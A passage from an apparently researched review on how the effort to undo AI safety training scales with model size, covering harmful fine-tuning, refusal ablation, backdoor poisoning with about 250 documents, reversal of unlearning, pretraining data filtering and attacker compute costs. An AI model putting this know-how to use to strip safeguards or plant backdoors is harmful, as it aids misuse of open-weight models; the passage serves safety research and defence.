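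The first, Bayesian correction pulls each family's estimate toward the average of all families. For harmful compliance after five passes, it gives Gemma 2 a β of −0.063, with a 96% probability that the true trend is negative. At that β, a tenfold increase in size would lower the score by about 0.15, whereas the regression across all families gives a rise of the same amount. For political slant, the corrected β is −0.141, and the probability of a negative trend is above 99.9%. The second correction, which does not rely on families resembling one another, gives −0.122 for harmful compliance (95% interval −0.207 to −0.035) and −0.141 for political slant. There is no clear trend for the backdoor under either correction.

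Gemma 2 2B was more vulnerable than other models of about its size, so the negative trend in the Gemma 2 family may reflect an unusually vulnerable smallest model rather than unusually robust larger ones. Bowen and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct.

Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, may also contribute. Google distilled the smaller Gemma 2 models from a larger one and trained the largest directly on text. If this gave the small models some of a bigger model's sample efficiency, they would learn from harmful examples unusually fast for their size. This is a conjecture, and Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment gives some reason to doubt it, because the distilled network did not inherit the original model's head start.

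The Gemma 2 trend was at least as strong for political slant as for refusing harmful requests, so its cause isn't specific to refusal. Gemma 2 is therefore a poor place to look for a safety-training method that gets more robust with scale, at least until someone compares its smallest model with models of the same size trained in other ways.

Without Gemma 2, the size trend is statistically significant for all three behaviors after every pass, except that the backdoor trend is borderline after the first. The statistical significance of the backdoor result therefore depends on one family out of eight. Excluding Gemma 2 makes sense if other developers are unlikely to repeat whatever Google did. But Bowen and colleagues considered excluding it only after seeing the results, and the estimates that include it are a safer guide to untested families.

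### Faster learning or weaker safety training?

The 2024 version offers two possible explanations for the trend. One is that larger models generally learn more from each example, which would include harmful examples. The other is that safety training may be easier to undo in larger models. If only the first is true, b equals a, and the relative restoration cost is the same at every size. If the second is also true, b is greater than a, and the relative cost falls as models grow.

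Results for the three behaviors weakly support the second explanation, since the restored behavior has the steepest trend. But its β is only 0.023 higher than the β for political slant, a gap about the size of the standard errors, and the scores differ in range and judging criteria. Answering harmful requests may also be easier to learn than a rule about dates, regardless of a model's safety training.

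Earlier experiments on installed behaviors support the first explanation in some settings and contradict it in others. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) planted 100 examples that taught models of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters to treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. They then tested the models on 13 classification tasks that were not in their training. The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified negative texts more than twice as often as the smallest one. The effect was no larger at 11 billion parameters, because the 3-billion-parameter model was already wrong almost every time.

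Larger models also needed fewer training iterations to reach the same error rate, which is stronger evidence of faster learning than error rates after a fixed amount of training. Wan and colleagues link this result to larger models' greater sample efficiency, which here helps the attacker. The trend held when all the planted examples had correct labels. With 100 of these examples, a larger model misclassified 55.6% of inputs, compared with 24.8% for the 770-million-parameter model.

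Their second attack had the opposite result. They trained models to repeat the trigger phrase instead of doing the task, which often made them produce gibberish. When the phrase appeared, the smallest model's scores fell by 36.9 points on average and the largest model's by 25.0. The largest model was therefore the hardest to break, although it had been among the easiest to bias in the first attack. Bowen and colleagues criticize both experiments for using three sizes from a single family and no statistical analysis, which is why they ran a larger study.

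Later work on planted behaviors is no more uniform:

- *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) poisoned pretraining data to make models leak their prompts when they saw a trigger. Compared with an ordinary attempt to extract the prompt from an unpoisoned model, the attack did slightly worse at 604 million parameters and clearly better at larger sizes.
- Anthropic reported in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters alike.

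Anthropic found that the number of poisoned documents needed stays flat as models grow. If the larger models also saw more clean text, though, this doesn't rule out that they learn faster. The poisoned documents would be a smaller share of their training, and faster learning could have made up for the dilution. Bowen and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 5,000 examples for every model, which avoids this problem.

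The 2024 version proposes separating the two explanations by testing whether the size trend is steeper for harmful behavior than for harmless behavior. An experimenter would fine-tune each model on a harmless habit it never had, using the same number of examples and the same filler text, and compare the two slopes. The test would need more than one harmless habit, since the trends for the two installed behaviors already differ. It would also need a score for the harmless habit that, unlike the harmful-compliance score, doesn't reward general writing ability.

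No published study appears to have run this test. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of research on how safety risks change with scale, describes the known laws of attack success as laws in the attacker's effort, "not in model size". None of the closest precedents it lists compares harmful and harmless fine-tuning.

The closest evidence is a study of emergent misalignment, the wider misbehavior that Betley and colleagues found after fine-tuning models on narrow data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and separately on secure code. They had each model complete 240 neutral sentences and graded the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Subtracting the secure-code result removes whatever damage fine-tuning on code does by itself.

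With GPT-4o included, the remaining effect grew with model size (correlation 0.67, p = 0.012). It was significant in both training runs only for the two chat models above 200 billion parameters, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Repeating the experiment with medical data gave a higher correlation of 0.90. An earlier study cited in the paper found that, between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, larger models were if anything less affected, but the result was not significant (p = 0.07).

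This comparison differs from the proposed one in two ways. The secure-code runs measure how much ordinary fine-tuning harms a model, not how fast the model learns a harmless habit. The test sentences deliberately contain no harmful requests, so they can't show whether a model has gone back to complying with such requests. But the study does record when the misbehavior appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every few steps and looked for the last version that was no worse than its secure-code counterpart. The table gives that version's step for every run in which misbehavior appeared. Two figures in a cell are from two runs.

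| Model | Parameters | Last unaffected step, out of 40 | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 8, 8 | 93%, 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 24, 12 | 97%, 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 36 | 99% |

Among the first four models, the larger ones misbehaved sooner. The largest also learned the coding task very quickly, as expected if larger models generally need fewer examples to learn. But Schreiber and Goldstein set the learning rate separately for each model, which could explain some of the differences in timing.

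The last row is harder to explain by size. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is DeepSeek-V3.1 before post-training and has the same number of parameters, yet it stayed unaffected until step 36 in one run and showed no significant effect in the other. Across the study, models that started out better aligned lost more alignment during fine-tuning on insecure code (correlation −0.60), and this held after controlling for size. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that the pattern may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. Still, a trend across chat models of different sizes can come partly from differences in how thoroughly developers trained them to behave well.

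## Is the cost already too low at every size for scale to matter?

The regression across 24 models used small doses of harmful data diluted in thousands of harmless examples. Someone who has a model's weights and wants to restore a suppressed behavior has no reason to dilute the data. With undiluted data, a few dozen examples restore much of the behavior in nearly every model researchers have tried, and differences between sizes become hard to see. The number of examples needed may be the same at every size, or it may fall with size but start so low that the experiments can't detect the decrease (a floor effect).

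### Fifty examples, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a 2025 paper from the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, covers the widest range of sizes. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested the chat versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 at five sizes each. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, another on 50 harmless examples and a third on 1,000 harmless examples. The harmless examples contained only safe answers, many of them explicit refusals of harmful requests.

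Dombrowski and colleagues then asked each copy 283 questions about biological weapons and counted how often it answered instead of refusing. They measured knowledge separately with the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. WMDP's questions are mostly benign, and the researchers counted whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so refusals could not lower the score. The table gives compliance before and after fine-tuning, and knowledge only before.

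| Model | Parameters (billions) | Compliance before | After 51 harmful | After 50 harmless | After 1,000 harmless | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 2% | 58% | 34% | 26% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 3% | 70% | 64% | 66% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0% | 73% | 74% | 86% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 18% | 78% | 77% | 66% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 | 3% | 80% | 60% | 77% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 74% | 51% | 66% | 59% | 51% |
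| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 75% | 79% | 62% | 78% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 43% | 98% | 94% | 91% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 20% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 21% | 92% | 97% | 94% | 84% |

In the Llama family, compliance after harmful fine-tuning rises by 15 points between 1 and 8 billion parameters, then by only 7 more over the next fiftyfold increase in size. With 283 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points, even before accounting for differences between training runs. In the three larger Qwen models, compliance falls slightly with size. After fine-tuning on the harmless datasets, neither family shows a steady trend above 3 billion parameters. The two smallest Qwen models complied with about three quarters of the requests before fine-tuning, so they had almost no suppressed behavior to restore and provide no evidence about how hard it is to restore.

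The training budget behind these scores was only roughly fixed. Dombrowski and colleagues chose a learning rate for each model and stopped the runs on small datasets early, so the harmful runs lasted between 4 and 24 steps. The 405-billion-parameter Llama trained for 20 steps and the 8-billion-parameter one for 8, but the larger model had a lower learning rate, so the extra steps don't show that it was harder to retrain.

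The answer also depends on how much general ability a model must keep. Fine-tuning hardly changed multiple-choice knowledge, but it did change a language model's ratings of the answers to harmless trivia questions. In the harmful runs, this quality score fell by 22 points in the smallest Llama, 23 in the 8-billion-parameter one, 13 in Llama 3.3 70B and 5 in the largest. If restoration counts only when general ability stays within, say, 10 points of where it began, the 51 examples succeeded in only one of these five Llama models, the largest, which would mean the cost falls with size. The three larger Qwen models don't support this, since their losses were 5, 7 and 8 points in order of size.

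Llama models can also exceed their compliance plateau near 80%. Dombrowski and colleagues tried refusal ablation, which edits the weights, without training, to remove an internal direction associated with refusing. It brought Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B to 98% and 99% compliance with little or no loss of quality, but they could not produce a good ablated version of the 405-billion-parameter model.

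### Why the gap widens

The headline result of the study is that the "safety gap" grows with scale. This could easily pass for evidence that larger models are cheaper to restore. The gap multiplies compliance by knowledge and takes the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original. Because fine-tuning barely changed knowledge in most of these models, the gap is close to

knowledge × (compliance after − compliance before).

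To split a rise in this product between its two factors, we multiply the change in each factor by the average of the other. The results for the biology scores after harmful fine-tuning are below.

| Comparison | Gap in smaller model | Gap in larger model | Rise due to compliance | Rise due to knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 to 8 billion | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 8 to 405 billion | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
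| Qwen2.5, 7 to 72 billion | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Above 8 billion parameters, three quarters of the rise in the Llama family comes from larger models knowing more. This understates the role of knowledge, because a model that guesses gets a quarter of the questions right. Between 1 and 405 billion parameters, correcting for guessing increases the share of the rise explained by knowledge from a little over half to about two thirds.

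In the Qwen comparison, compliance accounts for most of the rise, mainly because the original 72-billion-parameter model complied with 21% of requests while the original 7-billion one complied with 43%. After fine-tuning, compliance was 98% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. Larger Qwen models refuse more reliably before fine-tuning, but comply about as often as smaller ones afterward. Dombrowski and colleagues are right that the consequences of lost safeguards grow with scale, but their result is about capability and does not settle how many examples are needed.

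### A search for the strongest attack

The same training settings can suit one model size better than another. To reduce this problem, *TamperBench* tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model and one of nine attacks, then kept the most harmful result whose score on a general-knowledge test had dropped by no more than 10%. The harmfulness score, like the one Bowen and colleagues used, rises with the quality of the answers as well as the model's willingness to give them.

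The main experiment tested 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters, and all of them scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The worst-case scores for undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were all between 0.86 and 0.90.

The runs on larger models were preliminary and used 64 harmful examples with a 30-trial search. Qwen3 scored 0.86 at 32 billion parameters, against 0.81 at 8 billion, and Llama 3 scored 0.93 at 70 billion, against 0.83 at 8 billion. A second attack, tried only on Qwen3, gave 0.88 at 32 billion and 0.89 at 8 billion. *TamperBench* reasonably treats these as comparable levels of vulnerability. However, the 24-model regression's slope for harmful compliance implies a rise of about 0.09 for Qwen3 and 0.14 for Llama 3, which is not far from the 0.05 and 0.10 observed with the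 first attack. Two comparisons are too few to tell whether vulnerability stays flat or rises slowly with size.

Better writing could account for some of the rise. *TamperBench* found that instruction-tuned Llama models tended to score higher after tampering than their pretrained versions. Refusal rates were similar, and the difference seemed to come from better answers to the harmful requests. A 70-billion-parameter model probably also writes better answers than an 8-billion-parameter one.

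How easy it appears to restore small models also depends partly on how much lost ability the experimenter will accept. Without the limit on lost ability, the search gave Qwen3-8B a high harmfulness score but cut its general-knowledge accuracy from 59% to 18%. Relaxing the limit from 10% to 20% raised harmfulness, most noticeably in Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B.

### What a floor hides

Once every model has regained nearly all of a behavior, more training can't show which regained it more easily. An invented curve shows how large a difference this can hide. Suppose that after n harmful examples a model complies with a share n/(n + h) of harmful requests, where h is the number of examples that brings compliance to one half. Let h be 10 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 3 for one with 70 billion. The larger model then needs less than a third as many examples to reach the same compliance,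 and the exponent b is about 0.55.

| Harmful examples | Compliance, 8 billion | Compliance, 70 billion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 25% | 16 points |
| 5 | 33% | 63% | 29 points |
| 50 | 83% | 94% | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 99% | 100% | 1 point |

At 50 examples, about the number that Dombrowski and colleagues and *TamperBench* used, a threefold difference in the number of examples needed shows up as a gap of only 11 points, which an unlucky learning rate could produce or erase. At 1,000 examples the gap is gone. To find h, an experimenter would need to test doses between about 1 and 20 examples.

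*TamperBench* shows how a strong attack can hide differences between defenses. Under the full-strength attack, two defenses looked nearly useless, since no version of either kept the score of any of three 8-billion-parameter models below 0.82. The researchers then weakened the attack by capping the number of training steps and making only 2% of the data harmful. Under the weaker attack the defenses differed, and tuning one of them, Booster, lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. A strong attack could hide differences between model sizes in the same way.

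An experiment can miss a difference between model sizes by using too little fine-tuning data as well as too much. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained model on between 1,000 and 10,000 ordinary instruction examples and measured how harmful its answers became. Harmfulness barely changed at the low end, rose steeply over a middle range and then levelled off. If the steep rise came at different amounts of data for models of different sizes, the models would look equally safe in an experiment at the low end and equally unsafe in one at the high end.

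Harmful examples act at much smaller doses. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a result in which ten of them removed the guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, so 51 or 64 examples are already a large dose. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) tested the opposite direction. It mixed 100 harmful examples into the fine-tuning data of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then added safety examples in increasing numbers. A single safety example returned each model to its earlier level of safety. Counting examples therefore can't show whether a larger model is even easier to repair, because the count can't go below one.

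If the number of examples needed is too low at every size to show a difference, an experiment can count tokens or training steps instead, or weaken each example by diluting it with harmless text, as Bowen and colleagues did. Dilution raises the cost enough for differences to appear, but the measurement then includes any damage the harmless text does by itself. Testing doses of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 undiluted examples, with settings searched separately at every model size, would avoid that problem. If small and large models had the same recovery curve, the cost would be flat. If the larger models' curves had the same shape but sat further to the left, the size of the shift would give b directly.

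### A constant number of planted documents

The best-known result in this area showing that the data needed stays nearly constant as models grow is about planting backdoors rather than restoring suppressed behaviors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of the finding, reported by Anthropic, that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through the text that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total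 of 72 models.

The measure of success was how much the trigger increased perplexity, which is how unpredictable the model's output is. An increase above 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

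Training on ordinary web text does not teach any model to answer one particular phrase with gibberish, so this is an installed behavior. The result is therefore evidence about the exponent a rather than b.

At a fixed model size, the attack worked about equally well with half or double the clean text. This suggests that dilution by clean text matters little, in which case the larger models learned no faster from each document than the smaller ones. It is still possible that dilution mattered and faster learning offset it. If a backdoor needed a fixed share of the training text, the largest model must have learned about 22 times as much from each document as the smallest.

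At every size, the number of documents needed lies between 100 and 250, a factor of 2.5, while the number of parameters grows by a factor of nearly 22, so the exponent a must lie between about −0.3 and 0.3. If a were 2.1, as in the Python experiments of Hernandez and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter model would learn from about 600 times fewer documents than the smallest model.

A likely reason for the contrast is that the larger models' head start on Python came from pretraining, whereas nothing prepares any model to give a meaningless response to an arbitrary phrase. Souly and colleagues offer another possibility, based on a second backdoor that switches a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German. When they put more planted samples into each training step, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that learning a backdoor takes a minimum number of successive updates.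 If so, adding parameters would not lower that minimum.

A suppressed behavior is closer to the Python case, since the model has already learned it in pretraining. The constant count is therefore weak evidence that the effort needed to restore a behavior stays the same as models grow. One experiment by Souly and colleagues comes nearer to restoration. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger, so only the trigger was new to the models. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data. But the experiment can't show a trend with model size, because it covered only one open model and one whose size OpenAI has not published.

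The number of harmful examples may not determine the effect of every kind of harmful fine-tuning. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) used the changes in a model's weights to compute a coordinate that tracks how far fine-tuning has followed a harmful objective. Making the dataset four times larger at a constant harmful share hardly moved the coordinate, but changing the share while holding the number of harmful examples constant moved it every time. The coordinate doesn't directly measure behavior, and a trigger may shield a backdoor from clean data in a way that has no equivalent for general compliance. Still, if the share matters for restoration, the number of examples needed depends on the rest of the dataset.

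### Compute and money

Published prices for removing safeguards are low enough that the cost floor matters in practice too. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite 2023 work in which Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of Llama 2 70B for under $200 of compute. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that developers of tamper-resistant models often report resistance to thousands of examples or more, but that the best have held for only several hundred steps in tests by outsiders. They add that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear whether finding the training data is much of an obstacle.

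The largest open models are now far bigger than those of 2023. Willison (2026) puts Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters and 1.56 terabytes of weights. Applying the first section's compute formula to the 250,000 training tokens from its worked example gives the following.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Operations | Petaflop-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
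| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 1.05 × 10¹⁷ | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.007 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.05 |

Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters as Llama 2 70B. If restoring its suppressed behaviors took the same number of examples, and the cost rose in proportion to compute, the $200 ceiling would become $8,000. It would be about $1,300 with b at 0.5 and stay at $200 with b at 1. These figures are extrapolated from a single price. They don't account for three years of falling hardware prices, and they overstate the compute for any model that uses only part of its weights on each token.

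They also leave out memory, which rises with model size whatever b is. Dombrowski and colleagues had to compress the 405-billion-parameter Llama to fine-tune it on one server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a server has 640 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of Kimi K3 alone would fill more than two of them. The cost then depends on how long someone has to rent several connected servers, and much of that time may be spent loading the model and getting the software to run. Cutting the number of examples from 50 to 15 would hardly change that cost.

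Some behaviors may cost more than that to obtain. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot left cyber-related data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor model with about 3 trillion parameters whose weights it planned to publish. To the extent that this worked, anyone who wanted the model to have those hacking skills would have to teach them to it, at a cost closer to m(N) than to n(N).

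## When does the cost rise with scale?

Scale might help the defender mainly when the developer leaves data out of pretraining, as Moonshot reportedly did. Among models that learned a behavior and then had it suppressed, Gemma 2 is the only family in which larger models changed less under harmful fine-tuning. If a model never learned a skill, an attacker has to teach it. A larger model has more to learn before it matches an unfiltered model of its own size, but it may also learn faster.

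### Keeping medicine out of six models

The most detailed evidence on size comes from Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They pretrained transformers of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on educational web text, and tried to keep the models ignorant of medicine but good at neighboring subjects such as biology. Medicine stands in for dangerous subjects, which models this small would learn too poorly to test. A classifier marked the medical text, and Rathi and Radford compared three ways of handling it:

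- **Document filtering** drops every document that the classifier judges to be medical.
- **Loss masking** leaves medical tokens in place as context but doesn't train the model to predict them.
- **Token removal** also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

The filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost little performance elsewhere. Smaller models could not answer such questions even without filtering, so the comparison across sizes uses the models' error in predicting medical text.

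Rathi and Radford convert that error into compute. They train unfiltered models of different sizes and plot their error on medical text against the compute spent on pretraining. For a filtered model that used compute C_f, they read off C_b, the compute at which an unfiltered model makes the same error. The compute slowdown is then

C_f / C_b.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Token removal therefore left the model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. In this series, training text grows roughly in proportion to parameters, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size. The equivalent unfiltered model would have about 22 million parameters for token removal and about 330 million for document filtering. The smallest model in the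 series has 61 million, so the 7,000-fold figure relies on extrapolating the unfiltered curve below that size and is less certain than the 30-fold figure.

The two methods differ so much because medical text is scattered. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, while the document classifier flagged 18% as medical. Many of the unflagged documents contained a little medical text, such as a remark about food poisoning in an article on indoor farming, which document filtering left in the training data. Document filtering also removes non-medical text, since only half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical.

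The slowdown grew with size under both methods. Suppose unfiltered models' error falls with compute C as C^(−u) and filtered models' error falls as C^(−f), with f smaller than u. Setting the two errors equal gives a slowdown proportional to C^(1 − f/u). If f were half of u, the slowdown would grow with the square root of compute, and so in proportion to the number of parameters. It would rise about thirtyfold from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

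### The relearning test

The slowdown measures how far behind a filtered model is but not how fast it would catch up. To find out, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned filtered models of all six sizes on medical papers until each predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model of the same size. For each size, they searched for the learning rate that required the fewest steps.

This test shows the opposite trend. As models grew, the fine-tuning needed fell as a share of pretraining compute, both for filtered models and for models whose medical knowledge the researchers had tried to remove after pretraining. Larger filtered models followed this trend even though they were further behind.

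The amount of fine-tuning text needed to restore a behavior can rise with scale even if it falls as a share of pretraining data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for compute-efficient pretraining, the smallest model would be trained on about 1.2 billion tokens and the largest on about 36 billion. If the share needed fell from 1% for the smallest model to 0.1% for the largest, the fine-tuning text would grow from 12 million tokens to 36 million. If it fell to 0.01%, the text would shrink to about 4 million. These shares are invented, and Rathi and Radford don't report an exponent for the decline, so their results leave open whether a filtered model needs more fine-tuning data as it grows.

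The comparison with removal after pretraining is clearer. Rathi and Radford did this removal with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which fine-tunes a model so that its internal activations on the unwanted subject point in a random direction while those on other subjects stay as they were. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring medical knowledge took the following amounts of fine-tuning text.

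| Method | Tokens needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU after pretraining | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

The gap widened with model size because the cost fell faster for RMU models than for token-removal models. An RMU model has learned medicine but can no longer use it, so its cost resembles n(N), while a token-removal model never properly learned medicine, so its cost resembles m(N). If we use these costs as estimates of n(N) and m(N), relative restoration cost is about 8% at the largest size and higher in smaller models, which would make b greater than a.

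This study gives more direct evidence than the harmful fine-tuning studies that suppression gets shallower with scale, because it measures both costs at six sizes of one model series. But it covers only knowledge of one subject and one unlearning method, in models far smaller than commercial ones. Rathi and Radford also used the same RMU settings at every size. If those settings suited small models better, larger ones may have kept more of their medical knowledge for that reason alone.

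### Removal after pretraining

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight unlearning methods, including RMU, on Llama 3 8B. The methods were meant to remove knowledge related to biological weapons while keeping general ability. Before unlearning, the model answered 70% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

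Fine-tuning then undid most of this within 16 steps, using at most 128 examples. Accuracy recovered by more than 30 percentage points for every method that had preserved the model's general ability. A single step recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One method, designed to resist tampering, withstood eight of nine fine-tuning attacks, but its models had lost so much fluency that Che and colleagues consider the resistance unremarkable.

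All of these models derive from one 8-billion-parameter model, so the study can't show how the cost changes with size. It does show that the cost is already close to its minimum at that size.

### Filters that let some text through

Filters rarely catch everything, and what they miss matters more as training sets grow. If a filter misses a fixed share of the unwanted text, a model trained on 30 times as much text is also trained on 30 times as much unwanted text. The finding that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a model of any size suggests that a large clean corpus doesn't dilute a small amount of harmful text. Rathi and Radford found that even a slight rise in the rate of wrong labels made filtering much less effective. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through pretraining.

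They warn that the trend could reverse at larger sizes. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples a filter misses, or from a few examples in its prompt. The slowdown would then grow with model size up to a point and shrink beyond it. Their largest model is too small to rule this out.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, try to reduce the harm from unwanted text that the labels miss. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, such as one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer. Text labeled as about the subject can change only the reserved weights. They switch the reserved weights off for some of the text labeled harmless, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other text, including unwanted text that the labels missed, trains the whole network. After pretraining,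 they set the reserved weights to zero.

The first test of the method used stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. Leakage is the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would have to see to be as good at Spanish as the finished model, divided by the number of Spanish tokens that went unlabeled. In one run with 64 million parameters, 144 million Spanish tokens went unlabeled. After removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. Under data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

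Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, whatever share of the Spanish text went unlabeled. Shilov and colleagues explain why the method works by measuring which weights each kind of text changes. Once the reserved weights begin to specialize in Spanish, unlabeled Spanish text mostly changes those weights too, which reinforces the separation. The size trend is encouraging, but the larger models also saw more text. If leakage falls more slowly than the amount of unlabeled Spanish text grows, the model still retains more Spanish in total.

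Leakage also doesn't measure the effort needed to restore a suppressed behavior. Shilov and colleagues measured relearning at only one model size. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject, then fine-tuned it until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained without any safeguard.

| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens |
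|---|---|---|
| RMU after pretraining | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Reserved weights set to zero | 350 | 92 million |

RMU took about a seventh as much training to reverse as the reserved-weights method, which took as much as the stricter filter. Restoration took 50 steps here and 16 in the study by Che and colleagues, but this difference is not evidence that the smaller model is harder to restore. Each step here used 260,000 tokens of biology text, and the target was predicting whole articles rather than multiple-choice accuracy.

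### Rebuilding the network

Filtering and reserved weights both require the developer to choose the unwanted subject before pretraining. Lee and colleagues looked for a way to remove knowledge afterward. They showed that a randomly initialized network trained on a model's outputs does not inherit the model's hidden head start in relearning a skill. They then used ordinary methods to make a model unlearn the unwanted skill, and trained a randomly initialized network to imitate that model. The new network relearned the skill much more slowly than the model it imitated, in some cases almost as slowly as a network trained only on filtered data.

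Training a whole new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one instead. If θ is the set of weights after unlearning, the damaged weights are

(1 − α) × θ + α × β × noise,

where α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (a complete replacement) and β sets the strength of the noise. The damaged network then learns to imitate the undamaged one. More damage makes the unwanted skill harder to restore and the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

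The language experiments used models of 100 million parameters, so they don't show how robustness changes with size. The compute needed to remove a skill is easier to predict, because the strongest setting uses a large fraction of pretraining compute, which grows with model size. Suppressing a skill with a short round of unlearning still takes little compute by comparison, so developers have more reason to choose this weaker method as models grow.

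### The largest filtered models

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, nearly four times the size of Rathi and Radford's largest. They removed text related to biological threats from a corpus of 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering did not reduce the models' general ability.

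O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of specialist text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted throughout, and by the team's estimate their resistance was more than ten times that of the best methods applied after pretraining. But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' pretraining data, and the run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues argue that getting the data may be the harder part for an attacker, since the set of documents and test questions used in the study cost more than $200,000 to make.

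Their models are all the same size, and they leave scaling trends to future work. Comparing their result with results from the smaller models of Rathi and Radford or Shilov and colleagues wouldn't reveal a trend either, because the subjects, filters and recovery targets differ.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before the question, the filtered models did well. Models trained after pretraining to scramble their processing of the subject resisted this method, but no model resisted the combination of fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

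### No information, one step

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that a model with no information about a behavior need not take long to learn it. Their counterexample is a model with a single adjustable weight, a. The input x is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct answer is x itself, and the model's output is a × x.

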